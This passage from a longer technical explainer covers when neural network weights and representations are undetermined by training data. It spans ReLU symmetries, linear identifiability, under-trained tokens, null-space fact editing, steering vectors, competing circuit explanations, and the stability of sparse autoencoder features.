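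This theorem identifies the most robust solutions but doesn't show that training finds them. Braun and colleagues suggest that a preference for small weights, built into training or added as a penalty, may explain why different systems have similar representations. They describe this preference as an inductive bias that researchers need to justify in each case.

### ReLU networks

Most networks apply a nonlinear function between the layers, which removes much of the freedom to choose Q. A ReLU unit passes positive inputs on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If Q mixes two units before this step, the next layer generally can't undo the mixing. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) shows that with ReLU, the next layer can undo Q only if Q does no more than reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number.

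*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes two changes that leave a ReLU network's function exactly the same. Reordering the hidden units only changes the order of a sum. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive α multiplies its output by α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α cancels this. A single unit in a ReLU network is therefore better defined than one in a linear network, where any rotation can mix the units without changing the function.

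Other freedoms remain. Braun and colleagues use three more:

- A unit with outgoing weights of zero can have any incoming weights.
- Two copies of a unit, each with half the outgoing weights, can replace it.
- The first-layer weights can change along any direction in the null space without affecting predictions on the training data.

The null-space result also holds exactly for the first layer. The gradient with respect to a first-layer unit's weights is still a sum of scaled training inputs, so plain gradient descent never changes those weights along an unobserved direction. There is no simple formula for what the later layers do with that direction.

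To see how much freedom remains in practice, Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When the initial weights were small, the similarities between hidden representations reflected the ten digit classes. The researchers then changed the weights until the hidden representations of 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted class of every training image the same. Keeping only these classes fixed is a weak requirement, because the probabilities and the predictions for new images may still change. But the exact transformations alone were also enough to produce hidden similarities that no longer reflected the classes.

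They then tested robustness with networks from eight random starts, comparing each original with altered versions.

| Change to the trained network | Effect of input noise | Effect of weight noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled units | same as original | error rises faster |
| Added units with no outgoing weights | same as original | error rises faster |
| Duplicated units | same as original | error rises faster, but averaging limits the rise |
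| Changed weights along unobserved directions | error rises faster | same as original |

This matches the pattern in linear networks. With almost no noise, all versions had the same test error, so test accuracy couldn't be used to tell which hidden representation a network had. The experiment shows that the alternatives exist, but because the researchers constructed them on purpose, it doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to one.

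The freedom may also have a benefit. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, prove that under mild conditions, if the average target depends on the inputs at all, the best-fitting neural network predicts better than a constant. They also prove that for smooth models with identifiable parameters, a constant is the best fit to some data sets with a real relationship. Their simplest example adds a scale δ and an offset γ to logistic regression. When δ is 0, the original two weights can take any value, like the incoming weights of a unit with no outgoing weights. So a model that always learns something must violate at least one condition of the second theorem, but neither theorem shows that non-identifiability by itself helps a network learn.

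### When the hidden layer is determined up to a linear map

Some results firmly limit how much hidden representations can vary. The best known concerns the last hidden layer of a classifier or language model. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) consider any model in which the probability of answer y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the last hidden representation, a vector of M numbers, and g(y) is a vector of weights for that answer. The function f can be an arbitrarily complicated network.

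The proof compares two answers, y and z. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is f(x)·(g(y) − g(z)). If a second model, with functions f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities, then

f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(z)) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(z)).

Choose M pairs of answers and write the differences of their weight vectors as the columns of two matrices, L for the first model and L′ for the second. The M equations become L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x). If both matrices are invertible, then

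**f′(x) = Af(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ**

The same matrix A works for every input x, so one fixed linear map translates between the two models' hidden representations.

The result requires two assumptions. First, the two models must give exactly the same probabilities, which Roeder and colleagues expect only in the limit of unlimited data and perfect training. Second, there must be M pairs of answers whose difference vectors are linearly independent, which they call the diversity condition. This condition requires at least M + 1 possible answers. Language models usually have many more. The smallest GPT-2, for instance, has a last hidden representation of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

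Networks A and B have two hidden units but only one output, so a whole direction of the hidden layer can have no effect on the output. The second feature is missing from network A's hidden layer but present in network B's, and no invertible map connects the two. When the diversity condition holds, every direction of the last hidden layer affects the probability of some answer, so that layer can't contain a feature that is irrelevant to all the answers.

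The matrix A can still be any invertible matrix, just as Q can in a linear network. Multiplying by A can change the angles between representations, their lengths and the value of every hidden unit, but it preserves every quantity that is a weighted sum of those values. For example, if a weighted sum in one model tracks whether a text is positive or negative, a sum with different weights in the other model has the same value on every text.

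Roeder and colleagues tested the prediction on four sizes of GPT-2 with about 2,000 sentences. They reduced each layer's activity to its main directions of variation and measured how well linear maps could align each pair of models. The last hidden layers matched much more closely than three earlier layers, to which the theorem doesn't apply. The GPT-2 models have hidden layers of different widths and don't give identical probabilities, so this result is evidence for a tendency and doesn't test the exact theorem. In an experiment with image models, the match improved with more training data and with larger networks.

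Two models can give nearly the same probabilities even though no linear map connects their hidden representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) construct such pairs, whose predictions become arbitrarily close on average while their representations stay fixed. The usual measure of closeness, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, gives little weight to improbable answers, but the proof of the theorem relies on the ratios between the probabilities of all answers. Suppose two models both give the right answer a probability of 0.999. One splits the rest into 0.0009 for "cat" and 0.0001 for "dog", and the other does the reverse. The divergence is only 0.0018, but the logarithm of the ratio of "cat" to "dog" is 2.2 in the first model and −2.2 in the second.

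Nielsen and colleagues also found that some image classifiers performed about equally well but had substantially different hidden representations. They then defined another distance between models, based on how the logarithms of such ratios vary, and proved that models close by this distance do have similar representations. On artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and had more similar representations.

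### Statistical and structural identifiability

A representation that comes out the same in every training run may not correspond to anything real in the data. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates two properties. A representation is statistically identifiable if all models that reach the lowest possible loss share it, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the hidden factors that generated the data, such as the position and size of an object in an image. Both definitions allow a small error.

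Their main theorem also covers earlier layers, which Roeder and colleagues' result does not. The theorem assumes that the data determine the network's outputs and that the later layers roughly preserve small distances, so that a small change in the hidden representation changes the output by a similar amount. Under these assumptions, the hidden representation is the same in every run up to a rotation, reflection or shift, plus an error that grows the more the later layers distort distances.

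This assumption rules out the troublesome linear networks. A second layer with weights of 1 and −10 stretches some directions tenfold, and any second layer with fewer outputs than hidden units flattens some direction completely. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict Braun and colleagues, whose networks are free to distort distances. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the distortion is difficult to measure, which makes it harder to establish whether the theorem applies to a particular trained network. They point out that several common training techniques tend to keep the distortion small.

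The table shows the average mismatch between the representations of two models trained separately on the same data, after the best possible transformation of each kind. The mismatch is given as a fraction of the diameter of the representation space.

| Pair of models | Reordering units | Rotation and scaling | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, a language model with 160 million weights | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
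| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Nelson and colleagues describe the linear match between language models as excellent. The numbers seem less impressive, since for Pythia the best linear map removes only 40% of the mismatch that remains after reordering.

A rotation still mixes the hidden units. To undo it, Nelson and colleagues apply independent component analysis, a standard method that looks for directions along which the data vary independently. In theory, this leaves only the order and signs of the directions undetermined. In the Pythia pair, the method achieved 25% of the best rotation's improvement without using any information about how the two models correspond.

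Structural identifiability needs further assumptions about the world. The true factors must be independent and not normally distributed, and the process that turns them into data must roughly preserve distances. The model must also reconstruct its inputs perfectly. On four sets of images with known factors, Nelson and colleagues measured how closely each learned number tracks a single factor. Adding independent component analysis raised the average score of a plain autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) from 0.39 to 0.65, while the best of three specialised methods reached 0.59.

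The method was also applied to a large model of microscope images of cells, where differences between experimental batches can hide the effect of switching off a gene. For one gene, MTOR, a classifier given an altered and an unaltered sample from new batches ranked them correctly 66% of the time with the original representation, 68% after a random rotation used as a control, and 71% after the method was applied. No one knows the true factors behind these images, so the improvement shows that the new directions are more useful for this task, but not that they are the real biological ones.

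## Where does this occur in large language models?

A large language model as a whole is far from linear, but it has linear parts. In the first step, the embedding lookup, the result for words that never occur in training holds exactly. The inner layers also contain linear maps, but the inputs to these maps change during training, so less of the theory carries over. Claims about steering vectors rest on a linear approximation, and claims about circuits rest only on an analogy.

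### Tokens that never occurred in training

A language model splits text into tokens and looks up a vector of several thousand numbers for each one. Training adjusts these vectors like any other weights. Looking up a vector is the same as multiplying a table of weights by an input with one feature per vocabulary entry, equal to 1 for the current token and 0 for all others. A token that never occurs in training therefore has a column of zeros in the training data, like "Ulaanbaatar" in the news items.

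The input vector of such a token therefore keeps its initial value, or shrinks towards zero under weight decay, regardless of what the rest of the network computes. With a weight decay of 0.1, an average step size of 0.0001 and 500,000 steps, the vector shrinks to about 0.7% of its initial length.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used this fact to find under-trained tokens from a model's weights. The title refers to "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that became a single token in a widely used vocabulary. A model given an under-trained token may be unable to repeat it or may produce garbled text. When a model has separate input and output tables, Land and Bartolo mainly use the length of a token's input vector, which tends to be short for unseen tokens.

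Such tokens exist because a separate algorithm builds the vocabulary before training, often from different text. The algorithm repeatedly merges pieces that often occur together and keeps the intermediate pieces. Once "TheNitromeFan" is a token, the fragment "TheNitrome" hardly ever occurs by itself. Some vocabularies also include single bytes that the standard text encoding never uses, so ordinary text would never train their vectors.

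### Why output vectors behave differently

At its output, a large language model is a softmax classifier. It scores each token by the dot product of the last hidden representation h with that token's output vector, and every output vector affects the loss at every step. If a token is never the right answer, the gradient for its output vector is p·h, where p is the probability the model currently gives the token. Each step moves the vector slightly in the direction −h, which lowers p.

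Training data that lacks a token therefore still helps determine the token's output vector, but not its input vector. All unseen tokens receive similar steps, so their output vectors move in a common direction. To look for such tokens, Land and Bartolo average the output vectors of some tokens known to be unused, then rank the other tokens by the angle between their output vectors and this average.

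Some models use the same table for input and output (tied embeddings). In these models, an unseen token's input vector also moves at every step, so the exact result no longer applies and only the angle is useful. To allow for this when training small models for Indian languages, Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025), in *MUTANT*, added dummy tokens that never occurred in the training text and used the average of these tokens' vectors as the reference. A vocabulary with common multi-word phrases produced far fewer tokens close to this reference than an ordinary vocabulary of similar size.

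In a model with separate tables for input and output vectors, a token can be trained in only one of them. For example, the marker that opens a text appears in inputs, but the model never has to predict it, so its input vector is well trained while its output vector resembles that of an unused token.

### How many tokens are affected

Land and Bartolo checked their indicators on OLMo, a model with seven billion weights and public training data. The indicators closely tracked how often each token occurred in training, from the rarest tokens to the most common. They then tested behaviour with repetitive prompts that lead a model to produce any normal token with high probability, and counted a token as failing if its probability never reached 1%.

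Of 49,575 tokens, 191 failed. The 993 tokens that looked most suspicious from their weights alone, 2% of the vocabulary, included 175 of the failures (92%), whereas a random sample of that size would include about four. But most of the 993 passed, so a short input vector doesn't by itself mean that the model mishandles the token.

The number of under-trained tokens depends heavily on how well the vocabulary matches the training text. The developers of GPT-NeoX built its vocabulary from its training data, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in it. OLMo uses the same vocabulary but was trained on different data. Across the models Land and Bartolo tested, confirmed under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

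In *GlitchPatch* (October 2026), Tang, Qi and colleagues counted 22,026 "glitch tokens" in Llama-3.1-8B, or 17.17% of its vocabulary, and 29,451 in Qwen3.8-27B, or 11.86%. Land and Bartolo had confirmed far fewer, 556, in Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary is the same size as Llama-3.1-8B's.

The wider definition probably explains most of this gap. Tang and colleagues include a token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. A model receives a token as one vector rather than a string of letters, so it can misspell a word that appeared millions of times in its training data, or miscount its characters, for reasons unrelated to undetermined weights.

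Tang and colleagues repair glitch tokens by replacing them with shorter tokens that make up the same text, which fixed 85.10% of them on average across ten models. This should work for untrained tokens, since the shorter tokens have trained vectors. But shorter tokens also make spelling and counting easier, so the repair rate doesn't show how many of the glitch tokens were untrained.

### Facts stored in a linear memory

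Each layer of a language model contains a block with two weight matrices and a nonlinear function between them. Many methods for editing facts treat the second matrix, W, as a memory. A text such as "The latest Olympic Games were held in" produces a vector k, called the key. W maps the key to another vector, v = Wk, called the value, which carries information about the answer, "Paris". With the keys held fixed, W is a linear model with several outputs, where the keys are the inputs and the values are the targets.

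To store a new value v* for a key, an editor needs a change Δ such that (W + Δ)k = v*. With r = v* − Wk for the missing part, the condition is Δk = r. One solution is

**Δ = rkᵀ / (k·k)**

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) gives this as the update used by ROME, an editing method from 2022. It is the change with the smallest sum of squared entries, but for any vector u with u·k = 1, the change ruᵀ stores the same value. If keys have 10,000 entries and values have 4,000, W has 40 million weights, and a new fact imposes only 4,000 equations on them.

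Suppose a linear layer with one output has weights (0.3, 0.1) and the key is (1, 1), so the stored value is 0.4. An editor who wants a value of 1 can add (0.3, 0.3), (0.6, 0) or (0, 0.6) to the weights. A successful edit therefore isn't evidence that training stored the old fact in the weights the editor changed.

The choice does matter for other keys. If the value for the key (1, 0) must stay at 0.3, the change must be (0, 0.6). *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this. It collects the keys of the facts to preserve as the columns of a matrix K₀ and allows only changes Δ whose rows are orthogonal to every column. Then ΔK₀ = 0, so the preserved values stay the same however large the change is.

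A matrix P enforces this restriction by projecting onto the null space of the preserved keys. In the example, P keeps only the second coordinate. If the editor also had to preserve the value for (0, 1), P would be zero and no edit would be possible, because the two preserved values already fix the value for (1, 1). This is the same row-space condition as before, with keys in place of training inputs.

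Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. They then choose the Δ that minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²,

where K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of the new facts and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The three terms reward storing the new facts, keeping the change small and leaving earlier edits alone.

The test of the method made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, each replacing a true fact with a false one. The table compares the method with MEMIT, a successor of ROME that penalises changes to preserved facts instead of ruling those changes out.

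| Measure | Before editing | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model prefers the new answer | 7.9% | 65.7% | 98.9% |
| Model prefers it for reworded prompts | 10.6% | 64.7% | 94.2% |
| Score on neighbouring facts that should not change | 89.5% | 51.6% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit clearly did better, but the score on neighbouring facts still fell by almost 22 points. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys and requires an exact null space.

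### How exact is the null space?

Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that, in practice, the exact null space usually contains only the zero vector. With so many preserved keys, every direction occurs in at least some of them. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ are rarely zero, and they treat those below 0.01 as zero. AlphaEdit therefore relies on near dependence, and each edit changes the preserved values slightly.

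Liu and colleagues measured the total change in the preserved values over 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to the same model. It kept growing and was often larger than under MEMIT. One reason may be that the edits are large. To store a value exactly, a change restricted by P needs a length of at least |r|/|Pk|, which is large if only a small part of the new key lies in the allowed directions. AlphaEdit also lacks a term that penalises changes to the preserved values. Liu and colleagues restored that term and recomputed P every 1,000 edits, and their version still worked after 10,000 edits.

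Even a perfect projection for the sampled keys could disturb facts outside the sample. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) says that P is only approximate because the sample is finite. *EvoEdit* (2025) updates P after each edit and proves a bound on the error from the cut-off.

Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit's main results at 2,000 edits but found serious problems beyond that. After 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new answer in only 48% to 49% of cases, which is close to chance. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J had recovered to 98% and Llama 3 8B to 69%, but the other two had not recovered. Suresh and Hariharan suggest the null space may fill up, since an exact linear memory with q free directions can store only q independent new facts. But GPT-J's recovery doesn't fit this explanation well, and they leave open whether it is a measurement error.

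A model's design can also make the assumption of a linear memory fail. Gemma 2 rescales the output of the block before passing it on, so a change in W doesn't have a proportional effect. After 2,000 edits, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in only 45% of cases. Suresh and Hariharan consider the rescaling a likely cause.

The usual tests of editing may be too easy. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six methods, including ROME and MEMIT but not AlphaEdit, on questions that models had answered wrongly. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations. Those evaluations fed the model the correct answer word by word as it answered, and cut off its output at the correct length.

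All these methods use the null space of a finished layer, but W may no longer have its initial values along the directions they edit. As in a linear model, each training step changes the rows of W by combinations of the current keys. But training also changes the earlier layers, and therefore the keys. W keeps its initial values along a direction only if that direction is orthogonal to every key that occurred during training. If a sample of 100,000 keys from the finished model already covers every direction, training has probably changed W along all of them.

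### Do steering vectors have a null space?

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour, for example towards more formal answers. They usually compute it by averaging the activations over prompts that show the trait and subtracting the average over prompts that don't. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that infinitely many other vectors would work equally well. If so, a vector that makes answers more formal isn't necessarily the model's representation of formality.

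The proof uses a linear approximation. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores with respect to the activations at one layer. Adding a small multiple αv to the activations changes the scores by about αJv. If Jv₀ = 0, then v + v₀ has the same effect as v to first order. The proposition is that infinitely many such vectors v₀ exist whenever the rank of J is lower than the number of activations.

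The algebra is correct, but the condition may not hold. J depends on the prompt, and v₀ is undetectable from the outputs only if it lies in the null space of J for every prompt. A model has tens of thousands of output scores and only a few thousand activations per layer, so such a direction need not exist. The diversity condition of Roeder and colleagues rules it out for the last hidden representation.

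Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed each vector v from 50 pairs of prompts and added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Automatic classifiers then scored the answers to 100 new prompts. The researchers report Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, and treat values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. With 50 random vectors, the averages for the ten combinations of model and trait ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, and three were above 0.2.

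This experiment doesn't test the proposition, because a vector orthogonal to v need not lie in the null space of J. Suppose a model has two activations and one output score, which is their sum. If v is (1, 0), the vector (0, 1) is orthogonal to v but raises the score just as much. The null space consists of multiples of (1, −1), which are not orthogonal to v.

There is also a simpler explanation for the small differences. If v has a length of 10, adding a vector of length 1 at right angles turns it by less than six degrees. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions also probably has little to do with formality, even if it changes the output in other ways.

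Another of their measurements supports this explanation. They compared the raw output scores, this time using perpendicular vectors as long as v. A vector in the null space would have left the scores unchanged. Instead, the added vector changed the scores 85% to 105% as much as steering itself had in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama.

Adding a perpendicular vector to v changed the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress this difference, but it can arise without any null space, because replacing v removes its effect and adds a new one. If the two effects are equally large and at right angles, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, by Pythagoras' theorem. The ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73.

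Venkatesh and Kurapath also tried to measure the null space by recording activations for 200 prompts. In the middle layer, these varied noticeably in only 59 of 4,096 directions for Llama and 127 of 2,048 for Qwen. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that the directions with little variation are the ones that have no effect on the output. If each prompt supplied one activation vector, 200 prompts could cover at most 200 directions, so most directions would have shown no variation in any model.

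The paper also compares steering vectors computed by averaging with ones computed by taking the direction in which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54), but the difference between their effects was small (d = 0.19). Either very different vectors can have similar effects on sentiment, or neither vector had much effect.

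Trait scores on a limited set of prompts can't single out one steering vector, even if every direction affects the model's full set of outputs. Suppose someone judges steering vectors only by one average trait score for each of 100 prompts. To first order, each score depends on the vector through a single dot product, so in Llama, changing the vector along at least 3,996 of the 4,096 independent directions leaves all 100 scores unchanged.

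### Competing explanations of a small network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network by finding a simple algorithm and the part of the network, called a circuit, that runs it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether such an explanation is unique. The question resembles the one about undetermined weights, except that every weight is known and fixed, and the ambiguity is in how to describe the trained network.

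Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to interpret its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the units' activity. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

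Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Here they used a stricter test, in which they changed an intermediate result in the algorithm and the matching activity in the network, then checked that both gave the same output. They tried two algorithms for XOR, and both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements in the network.

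The median number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, it rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts from algorithms. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, much as more varied data leave fewer directions free in a linear model. But no network in the main experiment had exactly one circuit interpretation.

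In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They concede that these networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit in a circuit is a good reason to reject the algorithm it implements.

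Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that explanations don't need to be unique. On this view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control the network, and several explanations can do that. This seems reasonable if the explanation has been tested for its intended use. But the number of circuits matters to an engineer trying to remove a harmful behaviour, because disabling one circuit might leave another that produces the same behaviour.

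### Interference weights

A weight can mislead a reader even when training has set it for a reason. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes a case caused by too few dimensions in the network rather than too little data. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features directions that are not at right angles, an arrangement called superposition.

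Suppose a network must pass three features through a hidden layer with two units and reproduce them at the output. It can represent the features as three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The effective weight from one feature to another is the dot product of their arrows, which is 1 for a feature with itself and −0.5 for any two different features. If only the first feature is active, the output is (1, −0.5, −0.5), and a ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, which gives the correct answer. If the first two are active together, the output after the ReLU is (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). This mistake adds little to the network's average error if features are rarely active at the same time.

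Someone who read the weight of −0.5 as a fact about the data would conclude that the first feature is evidence against the second, although the two are unrelated. Olah and colleagues call such entries interference weights. Unlike undetermined weights, they would remain no matter how varied the data were, because perfect copying needs a rank-3 table of effective weights and a two-unit layer allows at most rank 2.

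Some interference is unavoidable when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, but the random seed affects which features interfere. Olah and colleagues trained two networks that each represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

Ignoring small weights doesn't always separate useful weights from interference weights. In a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the two kinds overlapped in size. A better test is to set one weight to zero and see whether the loss rises, but ten million features have 100 trillion weights between them, too many to test one at a time.

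Olah and colleagues present their note as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in its claims. They think interference weights probably matter much less than useful ones for judging whether a model is safe, but they aren't fully convinced. They mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. If that is right, filtering out the interference weights would give a clearer picture of what the network learned but would hide one of the ways it can fail.

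## How can one tell which weights the data determined?

Anyone who has a linear model's training inputs can tell exactly which weights the data determined, without knowing the targets or training anything. Someone who has only the finished model, or whose model isn't linear, needs tests that take more computation and usually give weaker answers.

### Singular values of the inputs

The cheapest test is a single matrix computation. A standard routine, the singular value decomposition, returns the singular values of X and a set of perpendicular directions in weight space. Keep the directions whose singular values exceed a chosen tolerance and make them the columns of a matrix V. Then P = VVᵀ projects any vector onto the row space, and the data determine a combination c·w exactly when Pc = c. One can measure the failure of this condition by

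**undetermined share of c = length of (c − Pc) / length of c**

If the share is above zero, the data do not determine c·w, and a larger share means the trained value depends more strongly on the initial weights. For a single weight j, the share is √(1 − Pⱼⱼ), so the diagonal of P is enough to check every weight.

In the experiment with two treatments, every row of X is (1, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 1). All three diagonal entries of P are 2/3, so the baseline and both effects each have an undetermined share of 0.58. The difference between the effects, c = (0, −1, 1), has an undetermined share of 0.

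A common default for the tolerance is the largest singular value times the larger dimension of X times 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the rounding unit of ordinary computer arithmetic. For very large data sets, adding up XᵀX in one pass and using its eigenvalues takes less computation. But the eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values, so a singular value a billion times smaller than the largest is lost to rounding error.

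The test can wrongly classify a weight as undetermined or as determined. If a feature records lengths of a few nanometres in metres, its weight may look undetermined because the values in its column are so small. Dividing each column by its typical size first prevents this. The opposite error is harder to notice. Suppose a model has a baseline and two features for the same temperature, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit, each rounded to a tenth of a degree. Without rounding, the three columns would be exactly dependent. With rounding, the test finds full rank, although the data contain only rounding errors along the extra direction. Reporting the singular values themselves is safer, because readers can then see how precisely the data fix each direction.

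The result also depends on which data go into X. After fine-tuning, a weight outside the row space of the fine-tuning data may still have a value that the pretraining data determined, so each stage needs its own test.

### Comparing trained and initial weights

If someone saved the initial weights w₀, or the seed that generates them, a subtraction can check how training treated the null space. Plain gradient descent moves the weights only within the row space, so

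**(I − P)(w − w₀) = 0**

The run from (3, −1) to (2.5, −1.5) passes because its change, (−0.5, −0.5), has no null-space part. The run with weight decay that ended at (0.4975, 0.4975) fails because its change has a null-space part of (−2, 2). Such a failure means something other than these data moved the weights, such as weight decay, Adam's rescaling or an unrecorded training stage.

The simpler check of which weights moved can't replace P. In the first run, both weights moved by 0.5, although the data determine neither. And if the data fix a weight at 0 and it starts there, it ends where it began.

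In large models, traces of the initial weights can remain after training. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) describes four language models with 291 million weights, one for each combination of two seeds and two data sets. Embedding tables were clearly similar between models with the same seed, even after training on different data, but not between models with different seeds trained on the same data. This alone doesn't show that the data left those weights undetermined, because a short run, or one that learns slowly along some directions, would also leave such traces.

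### Retraining from different starting points

Retraining takes as much compute as the original training, but two runs are enough for a linear model. If they start at w₀ and w₀ + δ and both converge under plain gradient descent, their final weights differ by (I − P)δ. When δ is random, the weights that differ are, with probability 1, exactly those the data don't determine. Runs that stopped early can also differ along determined directions that the model learns slowly.

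Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence, because the runs may share a starting point or a penalty. Suppose a researcher trains a model with 20 seeds in each of four settings, always on the item with both "Hong" and "Kong". A spread of 0.01 means the seed adds noise of that size to each initial weight.

| Initial weights | Penalty | Final weights |
|---|---|---|
| near (0, 0), spread 0.01 | none | (0.50, 0.50) |
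| near (3, −1), spread 0.01 | none | (2.50, −1.50) |
| any | 0.01, pulling towards (0, 0) | (0.4975, 0.4975) |
| any | 0.01, pulling towards (3, −1) | (2.5025, −1.4975) |

Within each row, the 20 runs agree to about two decimal places, so only a comparison between rows shows that the data did not determine the weights. Raising the scale of the initial weights from 0.01 to 1 would also show this. Changing only the strength of the penalty would not, because a penalty that pulls both weights equally towards zero splits the total evenly at any strength. A researcher who retrains should therefore vary the scale and centre of the initial weights, and the centre or shape of the penalty as well as its strength.

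*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same thing can happen to a hidden layer in a two-layer linear autoencoder trained by gradient flow. The conserved imbalance between the layers sets part of the hidden representation. Two runs from independent random starts almost surely end with different distances between the hidden representations of the same inputs, and more data doesn't remove the difference. With weight decay, all the best solutions for a given training sample have the same distances, so the runs match even though reconstruction error alone doesn't determine those distances. Several of the predictions failed in trained networks that didn't meet the theorem's assumptions.

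*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports a similar effect in small transformers. When trained with weight decay, all the one-layer models applied the same rule, based on equal counts of symbols, to unfamiliar inputs. Without weight decay, 18 of 30 applied a rule based on the first symbol instead. Anyone who had trained only with weight decay might have wrongly concluded that the data determined the rule.

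Results that agree because of a penalty can still be correct. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) generated data from known factors and measured how well each learned number matched one of them. The score was 0.994 with weight decay and 0.829 without, although a linear map could recover the factors almost perfectly in both cases. Knowing the true factors made it possible to tell which result was better.

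### How many features do sparse autoencoders share?

The largest body of retraining experiments concerns sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each of a language model's activation vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers then try to interpret these directions as candidate features. The dictionary has more directions than the vector has entries, so many different sums give the same vector, and only the requirement that each sum use few directions can single one out.

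In 2024, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* reported, based on two seeds, that training was robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They paired the features of two autoencoders trained with different seeds one to one, and counted a pair as shared if both its input weights and its output weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared. Across nine seeds on a smaller model, about 35% appeared in only one run.

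Three studies from 2026 give further figures: *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues), *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues). In the table, k is the number of features the autoencoder may use at once.

| Study | Autoencoder | Criterion | Features that meet it |
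|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | shared by two runs | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 features | shared by two runs | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features, k = 64 | found in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 features, k = 32 | matched in a second run | 91.8% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 features, k = 64 | matched in a second run | 54.5% |
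| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 features, k = 64 | found in all three runs | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 features, k = 256 | found in all three runs | 3.4% |

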